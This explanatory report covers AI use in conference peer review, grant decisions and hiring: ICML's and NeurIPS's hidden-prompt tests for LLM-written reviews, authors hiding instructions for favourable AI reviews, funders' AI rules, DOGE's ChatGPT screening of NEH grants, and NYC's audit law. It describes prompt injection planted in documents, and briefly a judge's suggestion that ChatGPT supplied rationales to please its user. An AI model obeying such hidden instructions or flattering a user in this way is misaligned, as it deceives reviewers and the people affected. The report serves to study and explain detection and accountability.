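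Authors who required the ban had to be willing to follow it themselves if they were also reviewing for the conference. ICML then matched papers with compatible reviewers and told each reviewer which policy to follow on all their papers, with a reminder on every one. The published rules allowed ICML to put people who preferred limited use under the ban if it ran short of reviewers, but the organisers did not do this to anyone who strongly preferred limited use.

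Nearly everyone under the ban had therefore agreed to it in advance, so a reviewer who broke it at ICML was usually breaking a promise as well as a rule. But area chairs recruited 486 reviewers late, and ICML required them to follow the ban without asking their preference. Some reviewers may also have accepted the ban only because a co-author insisted on it for their paper.

### Two phrases out of 170,000

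The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the paper's file, invisible to human readers, that asked any LLM to include both phrases in its review. Software then searched the reviews for the phrases, and the organisers call the whole method watermarking.

A dictionary of that size contains about 14 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2). If an honest review contained two dictionary phrases picked at random, the chance of them matching the paper's pair would be about 1 in 14 billion. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews ICML received under the ban, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 270,000.

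Real reviews are not random, however. Reviewers draw on a common stock of academic expressions, and one review may contain many phrases from the dictionary. A review with *m* of them contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so its chance of a false match is

*m*(*m* − 1) ÷ (170,000 × 169,999)

If a review contains eight dictionary phrases, it contains 28 pairs, and the chance of a false match somewhere among 53,000 such reviews rises to about 1 in 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues published the same figure after the rejections but did not show how they had calculated it. The same arithmetic explains why they used two phrases, since with only one, 53,000 honest reviews of this kind would produce two or three false matches.

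The calculation holds because the organisers chose the phrases at random and independently of anything a reviewer might write. Rao, Kumar and colleagues, who developed the method, contrast it in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) with tests based on how people usually write. Even if such a test rarely flags human reviews on average, it can repeatedly flag someone who happens to write like an LLM. It also becomes less reliable as people pick up expressions from machine-written text. In trials on more than 10,000 reviews, their method produced no false positives.

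ICML's organisers also had a person check every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and quoted it. A confirmed match is strong evidence that the review contains something an LLM wrote about the paper. It doesn't show how much the LLM wrote, or whether the reviewer also read the paper. This didn't matter under the ban, because any LLM use was a violation, and the organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Under the limited-use policy, a match could not prove a breach, since a reviewer could have legitimately given the paper to an LLM. ICML took no action on those matches.

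### What ICML found

Among the reviews written under the ban, the organisers found 795 that contained both phrases, submitted by 506 reviewers. They deleted these reviews. They also deleted the remaining reviews of the 51 reviewers who had matches in more than half of their reviews, and removed those reviewers from the reviewing pool.

The 506 included 398 reciprocal reviewers, authors nominated to review other papers in return for having a submission reviewed. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated, about 2% of all submissions. Area chairs had to look for replacements for the deleted reviews, and some of the rejected papers had already received a full set of reviews.

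Nobody knows what share of the violators this was. Kim and colleagues give several measures of LLM use under each policy:

| | Ban | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews submitted | about 53,000 | about 34,000 |
| Reviews with both test phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who reported LLM use in the anonymous survey | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written, from reviewers assigned a policy at random | 48.2% | 35.4% |

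The limited-use column shows that the test detects only a small share of LLM use. Almost all the surveyed reviewers had used an LLM, yet fewer than 3% of reviews contained the phrases. Reviewers who only polished their own text or asked about a theorem had no reason to copy an answer containing them. Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch only the most careless reviewers, who paste an LLM's response straight into the form.

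The survey suggests that ICML caught about one violator in six. About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban. If 22.5% of those who escaped detection had used an LLM, that would be about 2,400 people in addition to the 506 who were caught. But only about 7% of reviewers answered, and 41% of those who did had won the conference's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Conscientious people may be less likely to break the rule, or more willing to admit it.

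The Pangram detector's results suggest that the test caught a much lower share. If roughly half of the 53,000 reviews contained some machine-written text, the test caught only about 3% of those. Some of that text may have come from grammar checkers, which the ban exempted if the LLM use was inadvertent, and Pangram makes mistakes. The 3% also counts reviews rather than reviewers, and someone who used an LLM for five reviews had five chances of being caught.

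The difference between the two estimates matters for deterrence. In the invented example at the start of this report, an LLM saved a reviewer six hours, and a rejected paper meant 300 hours of lost work. But ICML accepted only 26.6% of submissions, so most papers rejected as a sanction would probably have been rejected anyway, and they could be submitted elsewhere. Suppose the reviewer therefore loses about 80 hours on average from the sanction. The chance of being caught over a single review must then exceed 7.5% to outweigh the time saved, so a one-in-six chance would be enough but a 3% chance would not.

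### What the ban changed

Most reviewers who obeyed ICML's ban probably weren't making this calculation. When Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who had not used an LLM why, 61.7% said they were complying with the policy. The last row of the table is better evidence that the ban had some effect, because those reviewers were willing to accept either policy and ICML assigned them to one at random. The share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written was nearly 13 percentage points higher under the ban than under the other policy.

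The effect appears much larger in the self-reports, where 77.5% of reviewers under the ban reported no LLM use, compared with 8.5% under the limited-use policy. Part of the gap between the self-reports and Pangram's results exists because Pangram often classes lightly polished reviews as human, which makes limited use look less common than it is. Some reviewers may also have been reluctant to admit a breach, even anonymously.

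ICML also tested whether its choice of policy affected decisions. Among papers whose authors allowed LLM use, it moved a random tenth (1,686 papers) to the ban and left 15,191 under limited use. It accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under limited use, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under limited use were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, though adjusting for length removed half of that small advantage.

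These results are evidence against the fear that limited LLM use by reviewers distorts decisions. They are less informative about reviews written entirely by an LLM, which neither policy allowed. The comparison is also imperfect because some reviewers of the papers in the second group were working under the ban. Compliance was poor under both policies. Among reviewers allowed limited use, 36.5% admitted something the policy expressly prohibited, such as having an LLM draft part of the review or identify a paper's weaknesses. The best argument for ICML's ban is that many authors did not want their unpublished work in a chatbot, and a conference that promises to keep it out should try to honor that promise.

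### The same trap at NeurIPS

Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, shared the method with the organisers of NeurIPS 2026, who used a similar test. Unlike ICML, NeurIPS did not let reviewers choose between policies. Its main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) forbids reviewers to use any LLM except on papers in a reviewing experiment, where they may use only the tool the conference provides. The review form required reviewers to confirm that they were following the rules on LLM use.

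The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes the ban more loosely, saying that reviewers could not upload papers to chatbots but could still use them for background research. If the handbook and the press coverage left different impressions, some reviewers may also have been unsure of the rule.

The test soon misled an honest reviewer, Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover. He found hidden instructions in the first of the eight papers he had to review and rejected it, thinking that the authors had planted them. This was a natural assumption, because researchers have caught authors hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable AI reviews, and both conferences forbid it. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every submission by an author of such a paper, whether or not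 all the authors knew. Auer withdrew his objection after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it on Reddit. He worries that others may have rejected papers for the same reason.

The organisers said they had written to every reviewer who noticed the text and told them not to penalise the paper. But a reviewer could have blamed the authors and given a low score without contacting anyone, and the authors would have had no way to find out why.

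Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of her own. She may have meant only that the instruction was the same and the phrases differed. If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, ICML's figure of 1 in 10,000 doesn't apply to the NeurIPS test. The examples in The Transmitter are stock expressions that a human reviewer could easily write, and a reviewer who often uses them might match repeatedly. The organisers have not explained how they chose the phrases.

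Auer objected mainly on grounds of trust, writing that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". He also thinks conferences should discuss how to use AI in reviewing rather than prohibit it. Atito called the hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review, and said reviewers get too much blame because they are "the visible point of failure". ICML's survey partly supports her, since reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate LLM use often blamed their workload.

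Shah replied that the method works and that he had hardly ever seen such strong support for anything in conference reviewing. He ran the ICML test, so he isn't a neutral judge of its popularity. Several respondents to ICML's survey praised it, but some called it "already obsolete", and the organisers had not invited the people they caught to take part.

The objection about trust is stronger against NeurIPS than against ICML, where most reviewers under the ban had chosen it or said they would accept it. A hidden test creates no work for honest reviewers who never notice it, whereas ICLR's 2027 rule creates extra work for those who declare LLM use. The test burdens reviewers who do notice it and authors who come under suspicion.

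Organisers could avoid most of those problems by stating in the reviewing instructions that the files may contain test text. The NeurIPS organisers told The Transmitter that they could not discuss the prompts in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention", but a general warning need not reveal any details. ICML's test was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and 795 reviews still matched it. A warning might reduce the number of people caught, but it would also deter some from breaking the rule, which a secret test can't do.

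### A tool that keeps a record

NeurIPS also studied LLM use through a voluntary experiment, without trying to catch anyone. It built an LLM into OpenReview, the website its reviewers use, and invited them to take part. It randomly assigned each of a participant's papers to one of three conditions: no LLM, an LLM with minimal guidance, or an LLM with more structured guidance. The experiment included only papers whose authors had consented. Area chairs assessed the reviews without knowing which condition applied.

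The system logged everything reviewers typed and all the LLM's replies. NeurIPS replaced all names with random codes, so the logs can show how people use the tool but can't be used to check a declaration or discipline anyone. This anonymity should make participants behave more naturally. The organisers had not published any results by early December 2026.

The experiment is a better test of how LLM assistance affects reviews than ICML's, because it logs whether and how each reviewer used the assistance. ICML could randomise only the rule, which many reviewers then broke. But in this experiment, reviewers in the unassisted condition can still open a chatbot in another window, and people who volunteer may be keener on AI than most.

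Many respondents to ICML's survey wanted conferences to provide a vetted, logged LLM for all reviewers. Kim and colleagues support the idea but point out that reviewers could still use other tools. The conference's tool would still give honest reviewers a confidential way to get help, and make it harder to excuse pasting a manuscript into a public chatbot.

### Papers lost through a co-author's breach

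ICML's heaviest sanction, rejecting papers, also punished people who had done nothing wrong. The conference had 76,159 authors and 24,661 submissions, an average of at least three authors per paper. If the rejected papers were typical, they had about a thousand authors, and probably more, besides the reviewers who broke the rule.

ICML had given some warning by requiring every submission to nominate a qualified reciprocal reviewer and announcing that a reviewer who failed in their duties could lose all their papers. The argument for a shared penalty is that the whole team benefits when strangers review its paper, so it owes reviews in return. If only the reviewer were penalised, a team could nominate the member with the least to lose. A shared penalty also gives co-authors a reason to choose someone reliable and remind them of the rules.

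But co-authors could do little beyond that. Reviewing is confidential, so they could not ask to see the reviews. ICML also showed assigned policies only to the reviewers themselves, so if a reviewer had accepted either policy, their co-authors might not know that a ban applied. In the survey, 9.7% of reviewers weren't sure which policy they had been under. ICML asked them two months after the review period, and some may have preferred not to answer, but a few may have been confused at the time.

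The penalty was also uneven because it depended on whether a paper had nominated the violator as a reciprocal reviewer. The 398 nominated violators had 497 papers rejected between them, since more than one paper could nominate the same person. The other 108 reviewers whom ICML caught had committed the same breach, but they were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, and the organisers report no rejected papers for them.

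NeurIPS handles late and careless reviewing more gradually. Soon after submission, it tells each paper's authors which of them are also reviewers, so they all know the paper is at risk. Reviewers who miss the deadline, and their co-authors, can't see their own paper's reviews until the overdue work is done or the response period is nearly over. Organisers ask reviewers to fix poor reviews and use desk rejection only as a last resort. They can't give a reviewer who has already used an LLM the same chance to put things right, but they could warn the co-authors in the same way.

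Neither ICML's announcement nor its ethics rules set out a way to appeal. The programme chairs, the integrity chair or an oversight committee investigate suspected breaches. The announcement includes thanks to reviewers who wrote in to admit theirs, but not the number who disputed the finding. Appeals are less necessary than they would be with a detector because a chance match is unlikely, but the figure of 1 in 10,000 does not account for clerical errors, such as comparing a review with the wrong paper's phrases or recording the wrong policy for a reviewer. A reviewer might also argue that the LLM was part of a tool the ban exempted.

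NeurIPS lets people accused of collusion or plagiarism respond before the chairs make a final decision, even though the chairs have little time. A similar step for LLM violations would have required ICML to hear from at most 506 people, some of whom admitted the breach anyway.

ICML could also have relied more on sanctions that affect only the person responsible. Under its ethics rules, it collects the names of people who break them and may share the list with other conferences and journals that ask. Some survey respondents suggested banning offenders from submitting papers for several years. A ban would still affect colleagues who wanted to write with an offender, but they could at least know about it when they decided whether to collaborate.

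## Rules for AI in grant decisions

ICML's reviewers had promised not to use an LLM, and the hidden phrases tested whether they kept that promise. Reviewers for public research funders make similar promises, but no funder appears to have tested them this way. The funders' rules apply to reviewers, but in the best-documented case of AI in a grant decision, the government itself used the AI.

### A signed promise

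In June 2023, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, issued a ban on generative AI in its peer review. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using LLMs or other generative AI to analyse an application or write a critique of it. NIH reasons that an AI tool needs detailed information about the application to produce a critique, and that nobody can guarantee where the tool sends or keeps that information. It therefore treats sharing even an application's original ideas with an online AI tool as a breach of confidentiality.

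Before a review meeting, reviewers sign an agreement certifying that they understand and will follow the confidentiality rules, including the ban on putting applications into online AI tools. NIH extended the requirement to members of its advisory councils. The notice contains no procedure for finding out whether a reviewer broke the agreement, so the official in charge of the meeting has only the reviewer's signed declaration. ICML's survey suggests that many reviewers break such promises.

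The NIH policy contains one small disclosure rule. Reviewers who need AI technology for a disability or other accessibility reason can ask for an exception, and must tell the official which technology they will use before they use it. Reviewers who disclose AI use on JAMA Network's form do so afterward.

The ban was still in force in 2026, when NIH listed it in a reminder about AI and research integrity that mostly concerns applicants. NIH now accepts no more than six applications a year per principal investigator, partly because AI has increased the number it receives, and refuses any application that AI "substantially developed". It also asks researchers to describe clearly how they used AI to prepare an application. NIH does not define "substantially" in the reminder, so applicants who fully describe heavy use may give NIH evidence for refusing their applications.

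### Confidentiality and delegation

Some LLMs can run on a reviewer's own computer without sending data to anyone. NIH's ban on AI critiques seems to cover them, but the reason NIH gives for the ban doesn't apply to them, and the agreement reviewers sign refers to online tools.

The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research for the European Union. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), its guidelines for panel members and remote reviewers, rests on two principles. The non-delegation principle bars reviewers from having an AI system understand or evaluate a proposal for them. The confidentiality principle bars them from passing the proposal to an external AI system. Reviewers may still use AI to correct their grammar or look up information on a proposal's topic.

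ERC works through nine questions, three of which show how much the two principles can differ. In one, a reviewer wants to save time by having a model summarize the proposal, and runs the model on their own computer so that no data can escape. ERC does not allow this, because understanding the whole proposal is a core part of the job, and a reviewer who relies on a summary is no longer judging what the applicant wrote. The answer concerns a summary read "instead of the whole proposal". Asking for a summary after reading every page is a harder case, although the first principle seems to forbid that too.

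ERC allows reviewers to use an AI tool to turn bullet points of their main ideas into paragraphs if the tool is secure and the text adds no new judgments. It would rather have the bullet points, since the content of a report matters more than its presentation. Reviewers may find it hard to keep new judgments out, since Saha and colleagues often saw LLMs add new points.

In its most debatable answer, ERC forbids reviewers who have finished a report from using an AI tool to check whether it misses anything important, because deciding what is important is part of the reviewer's judgment. But these reviewers have already read the proposal and formed a view, and they can reject any suggestion that seems wrong. At AAAI-26, one of the things AI reviews did best was raise points that people had not considered. The ban makes sense if reviewers would accept the suggestions without thinking, but ERC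 does not present evidence that they would. It also makes sense if applicants are entitled to a human judgment even when it is less thorough. That is a claim about what reviewers owe applicants, so better AI would not refute it.

| What the reviewer does | Does the proposal reach an outsider? | Does AI do the judging? | ERC's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads the proposal to a public chatbot | Yes | Depends on the request | No |
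| Has a model on their own computer summarise it | No | Yes | No |
| Has a secure model expand their own bullet points | No | Not if it adds nothing | Yes, reluctantly |
| Asks AI whether a finished review misses anything important | Depends on the tool | Yes | No |
| Uses AI to search for information on the topic | Not if they enter no proposal text | No | Yes |

A contract can solve the confidentiality problem. The ERC lets reviewers upload a proposal to their university's internal AI system if its agreements prevent the provider from storing the text or training on it, and keep unauthorised people out. But no contract can make delegation acceptable under the first principle. As secure tools become more common, confidentiality will rule out fewer uses of AI, and funders that object to machine judgment will have to say so directly.

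Delegation is also harder to detect when a reviewer runs the model on a laptop, because no chatbot company has a record of the upload. Test phrases hidden in the proposal could still expose it, because a local model reads the same file. The ERC mentions no check or sanction in its guidelines and does not ask reviewers to declare the uses it allows, so compliance depends on their conscience.

### What five funders ask of reviewers

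The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took NIH's approach in December 2023, forbidding reviewers to upload any part of a proposal to AI tools it had not approved. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees most of Britain's public research funding, told its assessors in 2024 not to use generative AI in their assessments.

In mid-2023, applicants to the Australian Research Council (ARC) complained that some assessments of their proposals were generic summaries that looked machine-written. One included the words "Regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT at the time. Applicants noticed because the ARC shows them the assessments and lets them reply before it decides. Within weeks, the ARC published a policy barring assessors from using generative AI. It told applicants to raise any suspicions through their universities instead of in their replies, and said it could remove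 an assessment if it found the assessor had broken the rule.

The button label was much better evidence of AI use than the prose style, since hardly anybody would type those words into an assessment. It worked like ICML's hidden phrases, though by accident, and it too could expose only careless assessors.

| Funder | Rule for reviewers | Must reviewers declare AI use? | Publicly known check |
|---|---|---|---|
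| NIH | No generative AI for analysing or critiquing applications | Only to request an accessibility exception | None |
| ERC | No delegated judgment, no leaks; help with language allowed | No | None |
| NSF | No uploading of proposals to unapproved tools | No | None |
| UKRI | No generative AI in assessments | No | None |
| ARC | No generative AI in assessments | No | Complaints from applicants |

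All five rules are mainly bans. None of the five funders appears to have published data on compliance, such as how many reviewers broke the rule or what happened to them. Even in the Australian case, the ARC does not seem to have announced how many assessments it removed. The lack of data is weak evidence that reviewers comply, since detections at the AACR's journals soon rose again after a ban that nobody visibly enforced.

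### The cancelled humanities grants

None of these rules would have applied in April 2025, when the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded, worth over $100 million. According to the federal court opinion on the cancellations, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), panels of experts, NEH staff and an advisory council normally review applications before the chair decides. NEH had hardly ever cancelled an award. An official who had worked there for about two decades could remember only "a couple" of cases, and the ones he described involved grantees who had not kept to the terms of their grants.

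In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each recent award's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, took over the review. Neither had a background in the humanities or in managing grants.

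Fox used ChatGPT to recheck the grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". According to American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for the grantees' side, he submitted 1,162 short descriptions and asked about each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain the answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

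ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, and a whaling museum's plans for a pavilion with a whale skeleton. Fox copied the explanations into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings to produce a list of 1,057 grants.

Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be on the list to keep, so a grant was ruled out if ChatGPT linked it to DEI. Most of the other grants were cancelled too. According to the grantees' brief, Fox and Cavanaugh went on to review roughly 400 grants from the Biden administration that neither NEH staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and they spared only about 40 in all, or about one in ten. For many grants, ChatGPT probably supplied a reason for a cancellation that would have happened anyway.

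DOGE did not tell the grantees that it had used ChatGPT. Their notices cited NEH's priorities and the President's agenda, but not DEI or the spreadsheet. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, whose name was on the notices, did not know about ChatGPT either. On April 1 McDonald recommended sparing every project whose "DEI Rationale" showed no real connection to DEI, evidently believing that a person had considered each project and written the rationale. McDonald later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel, and agreed that several of the rationales made no sense.

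If McDonald had known, he could have objected to the whole column instead of arguing about individual entries. That probably would not have saved any grants. McDonald's email to Fox conceded that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the notices, added McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside NEH's usual system. Disclosure can lead to discounting only if the recipient has the power to act on it.

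The case also shows that the reason for a rule affects what it forbids. Fox had searched a public database for descriptions of NEH's active grants, so the text he gave ChatGPT was probably not secret. A rule based only on confidentiality might have allowed what he did, whereas a rule against delegating judgment would have forbidden it, if it had covered government staff as well as reviewers.

### Disclosure by court order

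In May 2025 the American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations sued. The Authors Guild and seven individual grantees sued later. In July the judge, Colleen McMahon, temporarily blocked the cancellations. At that point the court had no information about ChatGPT.

The government argued that the judge should rely on the official record of the decision, which the agency compiles. The record it filed had 27 documents, none of which showed who had chosen the grants or how. *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, reports that McMahon ruled the record incomplete in December 2025. She ordered the government to search DOGE's files as well as NEH's and let the plaintiffs question the officials under oath. In January 2026 the government produced about 3,700 documents but withheld 96 as privileged.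 McMahon ordered it to hand those over too, and rejected a request to keep some of the material confidential.

ACLS (2026) published the spreadsheets containing the staff ratings and DOGE's review online on March 6, 2026, eleven months after the cancellations.

Disclosure through the lawsuit was slow but unusually thorough. The government had to explain what it had done, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could check its account against emails and sworn testimony. McMahon had warned of sanctions for failing to comply. A truthful statement in April 2025 that DOGE had "used AI" would have told grantees very little. The prompt and the spreadsheets showed that ChatGPT had been given only short descriptions and no definition. Testimony supplied the remaining details, and McMahon found no instance in which Fox had disagreed with one of ChatGPT's rationales and spared the grant.

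Few people judged with the help of AI could get this far in court. The plaintiffs here had national associations behind them, and 1,400 cancellations in a few days were hard to miss. An applicant whose single proposal fails has no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved, and Hong, who did suspect it, could only write to the editor. McMahon allowed the questioning largely because this was a free speech case. In an ordinary challenge to an agency's decision, the judge usually considers only the agency's record. The first record here was so thin that it did not explain how anyone had chosen the grants. A fuller record that left out only the use of ChatGPT might have satisfied the court.

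McMahon held that the record must include everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. By that reasoning, an agency that uses a chatbot to help make a decision should include the prompts and answers in its record. But the agency has to give that record to a court only after somebody sues, and it doesn't have to give the person affected anything at the time of the decision.

### Who answers for the chatbot

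On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs, finding that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalising grantees for a viewpoint, that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH's grants. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that the judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations.

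The government had argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the test and then adopted the answers wholesale. Fox also defended some of them under oath, including the classification of a film about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust as DEI. McMahon compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief. NSF's definition of research misconduct, which NIH quotes in its reminder, similarly covers fabrication by researchers, whether they do it directly or through AI tools.

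This was an easy case for holding people responsible because the prompt asked about the disfavoured viewpoint and nobody questioned the answers. A harder case would be an official who asks a neutral question, reviews the answers carefully and still passes on a bias the tool introduced. Lawsuits over hiring tools come closer to that problem.

McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. The opinion cites no test of this, and the wording of the prompt is a simpler explanation. Almost any project in the humanities relates "at all" to culture or identity, and ChatGPT had no narrower definition. The unflagged grants also suggest that it answered no fairly often.

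None of the three grounds was a failure to disclose the use of AI. DOGE would have had no more authority over NEH's grants if it had announced its prompt in advance, or if Fox had read every application himself. The three holdings also would not stop a funder with proper authority and lawful criteria from using a chatbot without telling applicants.

The government appealed on July 6, 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August. It had argued that the case was a contract dispute and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. If the appeals court agrees, it could overturn the ruling without considering who was responsible for ChatGPT's answers. Even if it stands, the ruling does not bind other courts, because it is a trial court's decision.

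In the meantime the government had to comply, according to ACLS (2026), which urged grantees to file their reinstatement paperwork by July 13. But the Authors Guild (2026) points out that the order requires the government to withdraw the cancellations, not to pay the grants immediately, so grantees may need a second lawsuit to get their money.

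## Hiring laws that require notice of automated screening

The New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) requires advance notice to job applicants about automated hiring tools, and published bias audits that an independent auditor must repeat every year. The law is meant to let applicants learn about these tools without having to sue. The scholars whose humanities grants the government cancelled learned about ChatGPT's role only through a lawsuit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

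### Which tools the law covers

New York City's law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple result about a candidate, such as a score or a ranking, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets that last condition only if the employer relies on its result alone, gives that result more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

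Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software. One interviews the 20 highest scorers, so it must audit the software and notify applicants. The other gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, so it doesn't have to do either. The two companies' application forms may be identical, and only the employer knows how much the score counts.

The law also leaves out tools that search a résumé bank or invite people to apply. Its duties begin only once someone has applied for a specific job, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Software that determines who hears about a vacancy can exclude people just as effectively as software that screens applicants.

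### A bias audit, worked through

The city's rule includes an example of an audit. A tool screened 1,390 men and 1,181 women, and 667 of the men and 555 of the women moved forward. The selection rates are 667 ÷ 1,390 = 48% for men and 555 ÷ 1,181 = 47% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selected most often, so for women it is

*0.47 ÷ 0.48 = 0.979*

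The auditor repeats the calculation for each race and ethnicity, then for each combination of these with sex. In the example, the selection rate was 44% for Black applicants and 52% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves a closer look.

Only one ratio in the example falls below 0.8. The tool selected seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.789 compared with white men. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, because results for small groups are erratic. These 17 women are about 0.7% of the applicants, so the audit could omit the only ratio below 0.8. The summary would still have to include the group's size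 and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but 18 of the 20 highest scorers are men. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet an employer that interviews only those 20 people will see nine times as many men as women.

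This law does not require employers to act on a bad result. In the city's second example, a tool that rates "culture fit" scores 25% of Asian women and 75% of Hispanic men above the median, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The figures may also come mostly from other companies. Employers that use the same tool can share one audit of their pooled data, and a company that has never used the tool can rely on an audit of other companies' applicants. The auditor must not have helped build the tool or have a financial stake in the vendor or the employer, but the city does not approve auditors.

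### Notice and fines

At least ten business days before using the tool on candidates who live in the city, the employer must notify them and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice can go in the job posting, in an email, or in a general statement on the employment section of the company's website. Once the website statement has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool on any applicant, whether or not they have seen the statement.

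Under New York City's AI hiring law, an employer's notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the city's rule does not require the employer to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, overstates this as a right to "opt out" of the tool. Employers also do not have to tell rejected applicants whether the tool counted against them.

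The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), another law firm, reproduces the city's schedule of $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after. Under that schedule, using an unaudited tool every day for a year would cost about $546,000. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so an employer with many applicants could owe much more.

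### What 391 employers posted

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the first law to require bias audits of commercial software. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, drawn mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

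These numbers are consistent with widespread lawbreaking but don't prove it. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such tools, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden an unfavourable audit. It might also have complied in a way the students could not see, since they did not submit applications and would have missed any notice sent by email. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the others are breaking the law.

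The compliance rate is unknown because we don't know how many of the 391 employers use covered tools. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 employers used such tools, and 9% if 200 did.

Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public, emailed the employers for the researchers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, which may be true, but nobody outside the companies could verify it. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. The remaining company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

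Disclosure rules can produce the kind of restraint that company showed, but it isn't clear that its applicants gained. The city doesn't require bias audits of human recruiters, so an employer can avoid the requirement by going back to human screening, where nobody measures bias. For the same reason, an applicant who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 doesn't know whether the company's recruiters would do better.

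Few applicants will ever read the ratio. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often gave up when their time ran out. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. Some of the others were diversity statements or privacy notices, and in some notices the company said it did not use such tools or did not rely on them alone.

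### Why the published audits look so good

The 18 employers had published 13 different audits, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. This may reflect which audits employers choose to publish, though employers might also be choosing fair tools. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors, and some said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

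An employer has good reason not to disclose a bad audit, because a published impact ratio of 0.7 is evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the city's fines. Unlike researchers registering a trial, who don't yet know the result, a New York employer sees its audit before deciding whether to admit that the law required one.

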